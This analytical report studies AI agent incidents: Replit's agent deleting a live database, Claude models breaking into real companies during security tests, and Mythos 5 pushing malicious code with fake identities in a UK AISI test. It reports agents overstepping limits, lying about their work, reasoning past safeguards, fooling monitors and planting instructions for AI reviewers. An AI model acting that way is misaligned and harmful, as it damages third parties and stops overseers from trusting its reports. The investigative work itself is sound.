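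| Nothing separated the agent from the live database | Records of the agent's permissions | Give the agent a separate database |

The evidence for the first reading is thin. After the deletion, the agent quoted a directive from the project's file of standing instructions, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". It could therefore produce the rule afterwards, but the rule may not have been in the text it was working from when it ran the command. The agent might also have misunderstood the rule's scope. Hackaday reports that the damage came from a "database push", a command that makes a database match the structure described in the code. A programmer would see at once that a freeze on actions forbids this command, but the agent may have treated it as routine.

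The agent's earlier conduct gives some support to the second reading. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion. He also complained that it covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and lied about a unit test, according to Briefly's *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data*. The fake reports resemble the behavior of coding models that learn to make their tests pass by any means, and they are better evidence of a learned goal than the deletion is. The ignored freezes are more ambiguous, because an agent that loses track of instructions in long conversations would also break freezes repeatedly.

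The agent's confession is weak evidence. According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had really wiped the whole database during the freeze "without permission". The question suggested its own answer, and a model trained to be agreeable is likely to accept it. The agent's claim that it "panicked" may also be an explanation made up afterwards.

The third reading does not require interpreting the agent's words. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, because the command went through and a lock on the live database would have stopped it. The missing lock is an operating fault and, in the taxonomy's terms, a vulnerability. Either of the other readings could also be true, since the open access explains why the command could do so much damage but not why the agent ran it.

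The false statement about the rollback needs its own entry. The agent had a record of fake reports, but a simpler explanation than lying is that it did not know the platform's features and invented an answer. An agent trying to hide its mistake would have done better to restore the data quietly, or to tell Lemkin that he could. Saying the data was gone for good made its conduct look worse. To check this explanation, an investigator would ask the same model about rollbacks in a fresh session, where it has nothing to cover up, both with and without the documentation.

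Replit's chief executive apologized, calling the deletion "unacceptable", and the company announced that it would separate development databases from live ones and make rollbacks safer. These are good fixes for the operating fault. But Replit does not seem to have published the full text the model received, its reasoning before the command, or any attempt to rerun the session. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether the instruction got lost or the agent overrode it. Public reports of such incidents rarely include enough detail to distinguish a malfunction from misalignment.

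### Why one repair would not serve both

In similar failures, Gupta and Lemkin each lost data to commands that an agent was able to run. But Gemini's command to create the folder had failed, and a simple check afterwards would have saved Gupta's files. The surrounding software could do that check without relying on the model, by refusing to move anything into a folder that does not exist. At Replit, the destructive command apparently ran correctly, so checking whether it had succeeded would not have revealed a problem.

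Separating databases would not have helped Gupta, who wanted the agent to work on the original files. A backup would have helped in both cases because it makes the damage reversible, though it doesn't remove the cause. Lemkin had a backup but nearly didn't use it because he believed the agent.

Asking the user before each risky command is another common safeguard. It would probably have stopped the database push, which Lemkin would have recognized as a breach of the freeze. It is less likely to have helped Gupta, who had no reason to refuse a request to move files into the folder Gemini had just proposed. Users can also switch it off. Claude Code lets them decide how often the agent must ask, and Fortune (2026) found that some coders prefer to let it act on its own, partly to save time. In the 2004 taxonomy, an accident that follows from such a choice involves a deliberate, non-malicious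 operational fault introduced by the user.

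## Claude's attacks on real systems during security tests: a revised diagnosis

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. Unlike the outsiders who tried to explain Replit's deleted database, it had full transcripts and could rerun the sessions. It first blamed the test environment more than the models. Six weeks later, after replaying and editing the transcripts, it concluded that the models had also been misaligned.

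### Four break-ins

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Anthropic uses them to find out how well a model can hack, so it switches off the safeguards that keep customers from using Claude for attacks. Irregular, an outside company, built the environments. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

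Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In each of the seven runs involved, a single model worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours.

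| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to plant a malicious software package that a fictional employee would install | It published the package in a real public registry, then used credentials leaked by one of the systems that installed it to enter a company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
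| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | It downloaded user records and changed some of them | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
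| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not abort the task | It entered an outside machine, changed settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its budget of tokens |

The registry removed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

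### The diagnosis of July 30

Anthropic first described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its test. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to attack something. Security exercises commonly include realistic details, so a model could not tell from a realistic target alone that it had left the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped without prompting.

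Under the working scheme, this diagnosis is an operating fault, with little or nothing wrong in the model. Some of the evidence already did not fit it well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Even in July, Anthropic said that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior, whatever it believed. Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognizing that its target was a real system.

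The diagnosis rested largely on the models' chains of thought. Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings a simulation, and Anthropic mistakenly took this as a report of what the model believed. When Anthropic later ran one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it treated the model's reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

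By August 31, Anthropic had named two likely alignment problems in addition to the security failure, though it was still investigating. It published its full analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), on September 9. The paper calls one problem biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

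### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system by showing fresh copies of the model each output from the incident separately and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled new evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

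Comparing 79% with 1% somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer a question that Mythos 5 could ignore. The 72% figure is more informative, since the copies judged at most 21% of the same outputs to be simulated.

Mythos 5 also had a reason for doubt that the copies lacked, because it had been told in its prompt that there was no internet. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prompt leaves a 1% chance that the internet is real, and each output is three times as likely to appear if the system is real as if it is simulated. After one output, someone who started at 50% should put the chance of a real system at 75%, while someone who started at 1% should put it at only about 3%. But if the outputs are independent evidence, five of them multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243 and raise the second person's estimate to about 71%. Mythos 5 can therefore be excused for dismissing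 the first few signs because of the prompt, but not for dismissing hundreds.

This reasoning fails only if somebody has built a copy of the internet so good that every output looks real, because the copy would then produce the same evidence. Mythos 5 relied on this explanation when it wrote of "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". That is an extraordinary assumption, and Mythos 5 never tested it systematically.

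Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 had settled on publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at about action 1,400. The model therefore seems to have recognized the risk at first, then gradually stopped acknowledging it as it put more work into the plan.

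The strongest evidence against the July account comes from Mythos 5's answers to further questions. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2% when asked why it was proceeding, although it had received no new evidence.

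Mythos 5 also acknowledged harm more often (27% of the time, up from 13%) when Anthropic described the model's answer as a private note that no operator would read. This effect is small, but it is hard to explain if the model was reporting what it believed.

### What changed the behavior of Mythos 5

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 attacked real systems only because it thought they were fake. If so, evidence that they were real should have stopped it. Anthropic resampled from two early points in the run, after editing the preceding output to hint that the system was either real or simulated. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, hints that the system was real increased how often it noted that possibility, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, regardless of the hints.

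The hints may have been too weak to convince Mythos 5 that the registry was real. A stronger edit supports this. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So its beliefs did matter to some extent, but it apparently needed to be nearly certain that the registry was real before it would stop, and treated any remaining chance that it was fake as sufficient permission. Anthropic's word "recklessness" describes this better than "mistake".

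In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 read, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model.

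The 90% shows that Mythos 5 could understand and obey the limit. The drop to 40% is harder to interpret. Losing track of an instruction would be a capability failure, but this is unlikely after only three turns in a model that could pursue one plan for more than a thousand actions. The reminder may instead have looked like something the model had already considered and set aside, because it had carried on regardless in the intervening turns. Either way, a scope limit at the start of a prompt may not be enough for a 30-hour run.

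### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorization to enter the system. It usually inferred that the exercise's organizers had an arrangement with the company, because it could reach the company's website from the exercise network and the names matched.

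Hints that the target was real barely changed Opus 4.7's behavior, as we would expect if the model already accepted that it was. In replays of the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 continued to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old left this at about 67%. But a notice from the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data and didn't change anything. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

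Opus 4.7 therefore acted on a belief about permission that it had hardly examined. In its reasoning, it questioned who owned the system, or whether it had authorization, in only 1.5% of reruns. Yet when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Anthropic's question strongly suggested the answer, as Lemkin's did at Replit, so these concessions show that the model could apply the standard when prompted, but they don't show that it already knew it lacked permission.

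Developers could probably have stopped Opus 4.7 by writing clear limits on every system, because it responded to information about permission wherever that information appeared. More information would have helped less with Mythos 5, which had started to doubt its theory and continued anyway.

### A way out for the research model

The internal research model, which Anthropic thinks was about as capable as Mythos 5, took the question of whether the internet was real more seriously. After its target disappeared, it spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing this and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. Some evidence supported that conclusion, such as replies that came back implausibly fast. But the model judged 31% of the evidence to be real, while a separate copy judged 66% of the same items to be. When Anthropic reran this period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

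When asked about the problem, the research model acknowledged at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of its answers it switched to concluding that the environment was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged much less.

Anthropic then changed the research model's instructions so that it could end the task with a command if the environment had failed. It had to give a valid justification, and would not be penalized. When reruns started from the point where the model lost its target, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it was deliberating about the internet, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of reruns. Like the rewritten prompts in the shutdown experiments, the new instructions changed both what the model was allowed to do and what it could expect to lose. The results therefore don't show which of these mattered, but they do show that the model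 had no fixed drive to keep attacking.

The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to abort its task after cutting off its own target, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and considers it less worrying, partly because of these attempts. Still, the model's reasoning never addressed whether it was authorized to enter the outside systems, and only about 1% of the reasoning mentioned that they might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise.

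In July, Anthropic was most encouraged that the research model had stopped by itself, but resampling suggests this was luck. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognized a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every further stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 more actions to reach an even chance of having stopped. If the decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth. The model stopped every time when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, and never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

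### Signs of unspoken doubt

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, translates the numbers inside the network into a paragraph of English. Another measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. If Mythos 5 had doubted that it was in a simulation without saying so in its reasoning text, these tools might have detected the doubt.

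For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the translations contained signs that the environment was real. Activity associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Anthropic considers both results inconclusive on their own because the translation tool can produce false content.

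The translations also consistently described 103 of 2,430 answers Mythos 5 gave to follow-up questions as rationalizations, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and would probably have gone on with the task, so the phrase may simply describe the text. The case against the July diagnosis would be nearly as strong without any of this evidence, because it rests on the experiments that changed what the models read and then counted what they did.

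### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, but it did find milder versions of the behavior. During Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, an automated classifier flagged episodes in which the model recognized a constraint and argued its way around it. It flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and 2.0% late in training. The most common argument, found in 42% of the flagged episodes, was that the tests would not check for a violation.

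More rarely, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest conduct by reasoning that a website or application was fake, which is the behavior closest to the incident. This happened in about 0.025% of its training episodes. In one, it paid with a coworker's credit card, reasoning that this was "a sandbox anyway". These episodes were concentrated in tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, some of which were defective and could not be solved.

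In those episodes the model was right, since the websites *were* fake. Similarly, in CoinRun the coin was always at the right-hand end. If a model trains almost entirely in simulations, it can always safely conclude that it is in one, and nothing in training distinguishes a model that checks from one that assumes this. Anthropic suggests that its models may be biased toward this conclusion whenever they are uncertain. Such a bias would be a training fault and would explain the false belief, but not why a model would think that anything is permitted in a simulation.

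These behaviors became less common during training, so Anthropic infers that its training tasks did not consistently reward them. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the classifier can only count reasoning that the model wrote down, and the mild forms may have little to do with the severe one. Across models, the rate in training did not reliably predict how biased the finished model was.

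Better evidence comes from a few training tasks that Anthropic built to teach models where to stop, then left out of the released version of Mythos 5. In one type, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake.

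To measure the effect, Anthropic continued training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a more diverse set of alignment tasks. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios. The average was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the new version. Because both versions started from the same checkpoint, this comparison is the investigation's strongest evidence about the bias's origin. It shows that training could have reduced the bias, but not what caused it, as the bias was already present at the checkpoint.

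The released version of Mythos 5 also differed from the other candidate in that its rewards penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. This penalty might also teach a model not to ask necessary questions, such as whether a system is in scope. Anthropic does not report testing the penalty separately.

### Replications, and a model trained to cheat

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations and ran them on eight of its models. In an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, such as breaking into an outside system or deceiving a person. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say how much of their behavior would carry over to real systems. An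 automated auditor was also trying to provoke misconduct, which probably inflated all the rates.

Biased reasoning alone does not explain these differences. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for bias in the 12 scenarios but took severely harmful actions in only 21% of runs. A model may need to be both biased and unusually persistent to do as much damage as Mythos 5 did.

A separate simulation copied parts of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents coordinated that attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board, and the simulation included a board with notes from other agents. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack in the experiment on faulty coding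 tasks attacked it in 38% of runs.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that heavy reward hacking in training may raise the risk of such attacks, and suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape their test environments. The first claim is well supported for this one model, but the result is weak evidence about what caused Claude's own incidents. Mythos 5 never attacked in the Hugging Face simulation, yet it was by far the most harmful model in the simulation of its own incident. If reward hacking caused both behaviors, one would expect some overlap. The two simulations may instead bring out different tendencies: to win by any available route, and to continue an assigned attack after leaving the exercise.

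### Operating fault, missing instruction, learned disposition

The September analysis adds faults to the July diagnosis without removing any.

| Fault | Origin | Nature | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet connection was open | Operation | Nothing wrong in the model | Seal the environment and check it before each test |
| Targets went offline, and one abort command failed | Operation | Nothing wrong in the model | Confirm that the task is solvable and that the model can stop |
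| The prompts set no limits on where to search | Specification | Nothing wrong in the model | State what is out of scope |
| Mythos 5 carried on unless it was certain of doing harm | Probably training | Learned goal | Reward stopping at legitimate obstacles |
| Opus 4.7 assumed that it had permission | Unknown | Learned goal or capability limit | State the limits, and train the model to check them |

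The missing limits count as a specification fault because a model could have followed every word of the prompt and still attacked a real company. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection is open, whereas a model that finds a claim contradicted by an open connection might explain the contradiction by concluding that the internet is fake.

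In dependability terms, the open connection was a vulnerability and the models' dispositions were dormant faults. These faults became active when the models faced an exercise with no reachable solution, a way out to the internet and mixed signals about what was real. Anthropic had never tested its models under that combination of conditions. It believes a properly isolated environment would have prevented all four incidents, which is probably true, but repairing the environment would not change the models' dispositions. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests, and according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

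The entry for Mythos 5 is the most contestable. Its errors could reflect a capability limit, since anchoring on an early conclusion is a common weakness in reasoning and a model may be unable to escape it. The evidence for a learned goal is that the errors favored continuing the task, that Mythos 5 revised its estimates under questioning without new evidence, and that it often kept going when it acknowledged a risk. It would help to test the model by telling it at the start that its targets are real and off limits, then gradually supplying evidence that they are simulated. A model that merely anchors would accept this as slowly as Mythos 5 accepted the opposite, while one that reasons toward finishing its task would accept it quickly.

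Mythos 5 fits this report's definition of misalignment fairly clearly, because it could have stopped and, at least early on, could tell that publishing the package might be wrong. The research model is a weaker case of misalignment because it made a real effort to find out where it was. Opus 4.7 is somewhere between the two.

### Does "deliberate, non-malicious" describe recklessness?

If we treat Mythos 5 as an actor, its behavior is closest to what the 2004 taxonomy classes as a deliberate, non-malicious fault, or bad decision. It intended to harm its fictional target, as the exercise required, but there is no evidence that it intended to harm anyone real.

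The deliberate, non-malicious class fits loosely for two reasons. First, a reckless actor knows only that there is a risk of harm, and the class doesn't account for how large the risk was or how easily the actor could have checked. It would cover both an engineer who skips a minor test to save money and an agent that publishes malware on a hunch that the internet is fake. Second, the label changes during the run. "Deliberate" is defensible at about action 80, when Mythos 5 was considering whether the attack was real. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged a real-world effect, and the same act looks more like a mistake. An investigator would have to decide whether a model that has reasoned away its concern about a risk still counts as knowing about that risk.

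Opus 4.7 fits the class even less well, because it hardly considered permission at all, which resembles an omission fault. The class does perfectly fit Anthropic's decision to release the version of Mythos 5 without the alignment tasks. The people who made that decision knowingly accepted a small, uncertain loss of alignment in exchange for usability, and they meant no harm.

### The developer as investigator

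Anthropic reports several weaknesses in its methods. The wording of a question changed the models' answers. Other AI models graded most of the results, and people could not check them all. A model replayed from the middle of an attack may continue partly because the attack is already under way. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic puts the most trust in comparisons between conditions, which is sensible because a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually distort the results in both conditions. It also says it generally trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than resampling or interpretability, because researchers have more experience with them. That preference is strange, because taking the chain of thought at face value produced the wrong diagnosis in this investigation.

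Anthropic also has a large financial interest in the diagnosis. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was preparing a stock market listing expected to value it at more than $1 trillion, and that fears about autonomous agents could put the listing at risk. A fault in a contractor's test environment would therefore be much less damaging to Anthropic than a fault in its product. The September conclusion went against this interest, which makes it more credible. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can check the most serious case.

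The reassuring parts of the September analysis deserve more caution. Anthropic writes that the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out an attack. But in its own simulations of ordinary software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in about 60% of runs. Those tasks were unusual because they could not be completed any other way, but the databases and folders deleted in 2025 suggest that agents do meet obstacles in everyday work. Anthropic's evidence that newer models reason less selectively is also limited, because the company built the 12 scenarios to elicit biased reasoning from Mythos 5 and other production models. Newer models may do better on them only because they fail in different ways.

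An outside investigation could settle some of this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which "motives" drove an agent's misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them. Anthropic has made good progress on identifying the motives but much less on explaining where they came from. The company signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

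METR has apparently published no findings on the four incidents as of early December 2026. Its list of updates up to November 5 includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports but nothing on the break-ins. One of those reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but discloses there that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Any study of where Mythos 5's disposition came from would depend on training data and rewards, which are among the things a developer has most reason to keep from competitors.

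## The UK AI Security Institute incident: two investigations of one model

Both diagnoses of the break-ins came from Anthropic, which had developed the model. A similar incident that July is a better check on whether the classification depends on who investigates, because two organizations investigated it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had run the test, and Anthropic had developed the model responsible for most of the attempted damage.

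On July 28, 2026, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

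XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When those failed, it concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a public platform for sharing code, and searched there for a project to corrupt. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack because it reaches the target through software the target installs. Mythos 5 chose a project whose developer had nothing to do with the exercise. It got around GitHub's sign-up checks, submitted malicious code as a proposed change and used fake identities to press the developer to accept it. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 claimed it had made an "honest mistake", appeared to fix the problem and then tried to put the malicious code back. The developer never accepted the change, and the run ended when the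 model used up its token budget.

Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in eight other runs, which Anthropic examined. In six, it repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. In five, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions for that reviewer. It also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's account. The institute has found no harm from any of the runs.

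These runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In dependability terms, one run's failure became an external fault for later runs. Nine out of 43 runs is therefore a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this with nothing left behind by earlier runs.

### Two investigators with opposite interests

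Both investigators accepted part of the blame, even though a fault in the test would embarrass UK AISI and a fault in the model would embarrass Anthropic. Their admissions are therefore more credible than accusations would have been. UK AISI wrote that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behavior. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

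The two investigations were not fully independent. The teams discussed their findings as they worked, and the institute used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to run its simulations and classify the results. Any bias in how Opus 5 judges other Claude models would affect the institute's numbers.

The institute also uses "alignment" in a wider sense than the Codex paper does. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines it as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. An agent that cannot understand a limit would also fail that standard, so "alignment failure" in the institute's reports does not by itself rule out a lack of capability. The institute's experiments go further than this definition by testing what the model knew.

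### Telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was real

A long run produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used this step to change the information Mythos 5 had. They took the worst run at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code, edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second model with no internet access simulated replies from the outside world. In a separate branch, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions instead of letting it continue the task.

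The original summary described real people with words such as "persona" and parts of the real environment as a "sim". It presented a guess from early in the run as fact, and the model later worked from it, which is how errors spread in the classical scheme. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones in all their experiments, so the original wording does not explain what follows.

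They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to 16. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behavior did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where "continued" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. A sample this small is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%, though even that would be remarkable in a model that could say the attack was wrong.

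An instruction worked much better at preventing attacks than the facts had. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, on top of the 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs. The model could therefore read the summary and act on it, so it probably had not overlooked the other edits. The three remaining attacks are worrying, though other parts of the summary contradicted the new section, and developers usually put such limits in the main prompt.

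This mostly matches Anthropic's September experiments, with one apparent conflict. In those experiments, a line saying that the registry was live kept Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route, but here the model carried on after being told that a real person was at the other end. The difference may come from what each team counted, since Anthropic's figure left out attempts to find another place to upload. The format may also matter, because the model read a single plain line about the system it was using in Anthropic's experiments and a long summary of work already under way here.

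Like Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 frequently attacked in conditions where they said that a real person would be harmed. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. But when Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, without mentioning harm, a clear gap between answers and actions remained only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A question about harming real people is leading, so the evidence against Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 is weaker.

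### The two verdicts side by side

Anthropic worked mainly from the record of what happened, studying the worst transcript closely and reviewing the other eight. It judged the case about as serious as the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, although the model strayed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summarizes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

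| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Edited replays of the worst run, and 100 invented scenarios | The worst transcript and eight others, and a comparison with other models |
| What was wrong in the model | Reasoning biased toward finishing the task, and answers that did not match its actions | Dishonesty toward real people and actions beyond the task's scope |
| Most aggressive model | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
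| Why newer models attacked less | Perhaps because they recognized an alignment test | Perhaps because of better alignment training |

Although the two verdicts in the second row appear to disagree, both depend on whether the model's claim that the maintainer was fictional excuses its fake identities. Lying to a fictional employee may be part of a security exercise, so calling the fake identities dishonest makes sense only if that claim does not excuse them. The institute's experiments are the best evidence that it does not.

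XenoSpectrum also summarizes a finding that recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. This is compatible with the replays, because Järviniemi and colleagues intervened after Mythos 5 had chosen its victim and written its code. Telling it the same facts before it chose a victim might have worked better.

In the working scheme, both investigations support recording a learned goal in Mythos 5, a tendency to complete the task by routes it could recognize as off limits. Neither establishes where this tendency came from, though Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models whose conclusions depend partly on whether those conclusions help finish a task. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lacked details of Anthropic's training.

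### Better training, or recognizing the test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security challenges. Each names a permitted target and opens with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They measured how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and what reason it gave in its chain of thought when it did not.

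| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
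| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros at the bottom should be classified differently. Opus 5.5 never developed an attack, and mostly said that attacking was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, but mostly reported that something prevented it from going further. Its zero may reflect a capability limit that keeps a bad tendency dormant. If so, making the model more capable would activate the fault, which fits the rise among OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low as well, because in 153 of its 200 runs it filled its available memory before the exercise was over.

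The two organizations disagree about what caused the fall from 60% to almost nothing among the Claude models. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. The institute cannot rule out that the newer models behaved better because they knew what the exercise was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and named alignment as a purpose in 45% of answers when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models did both far more often.

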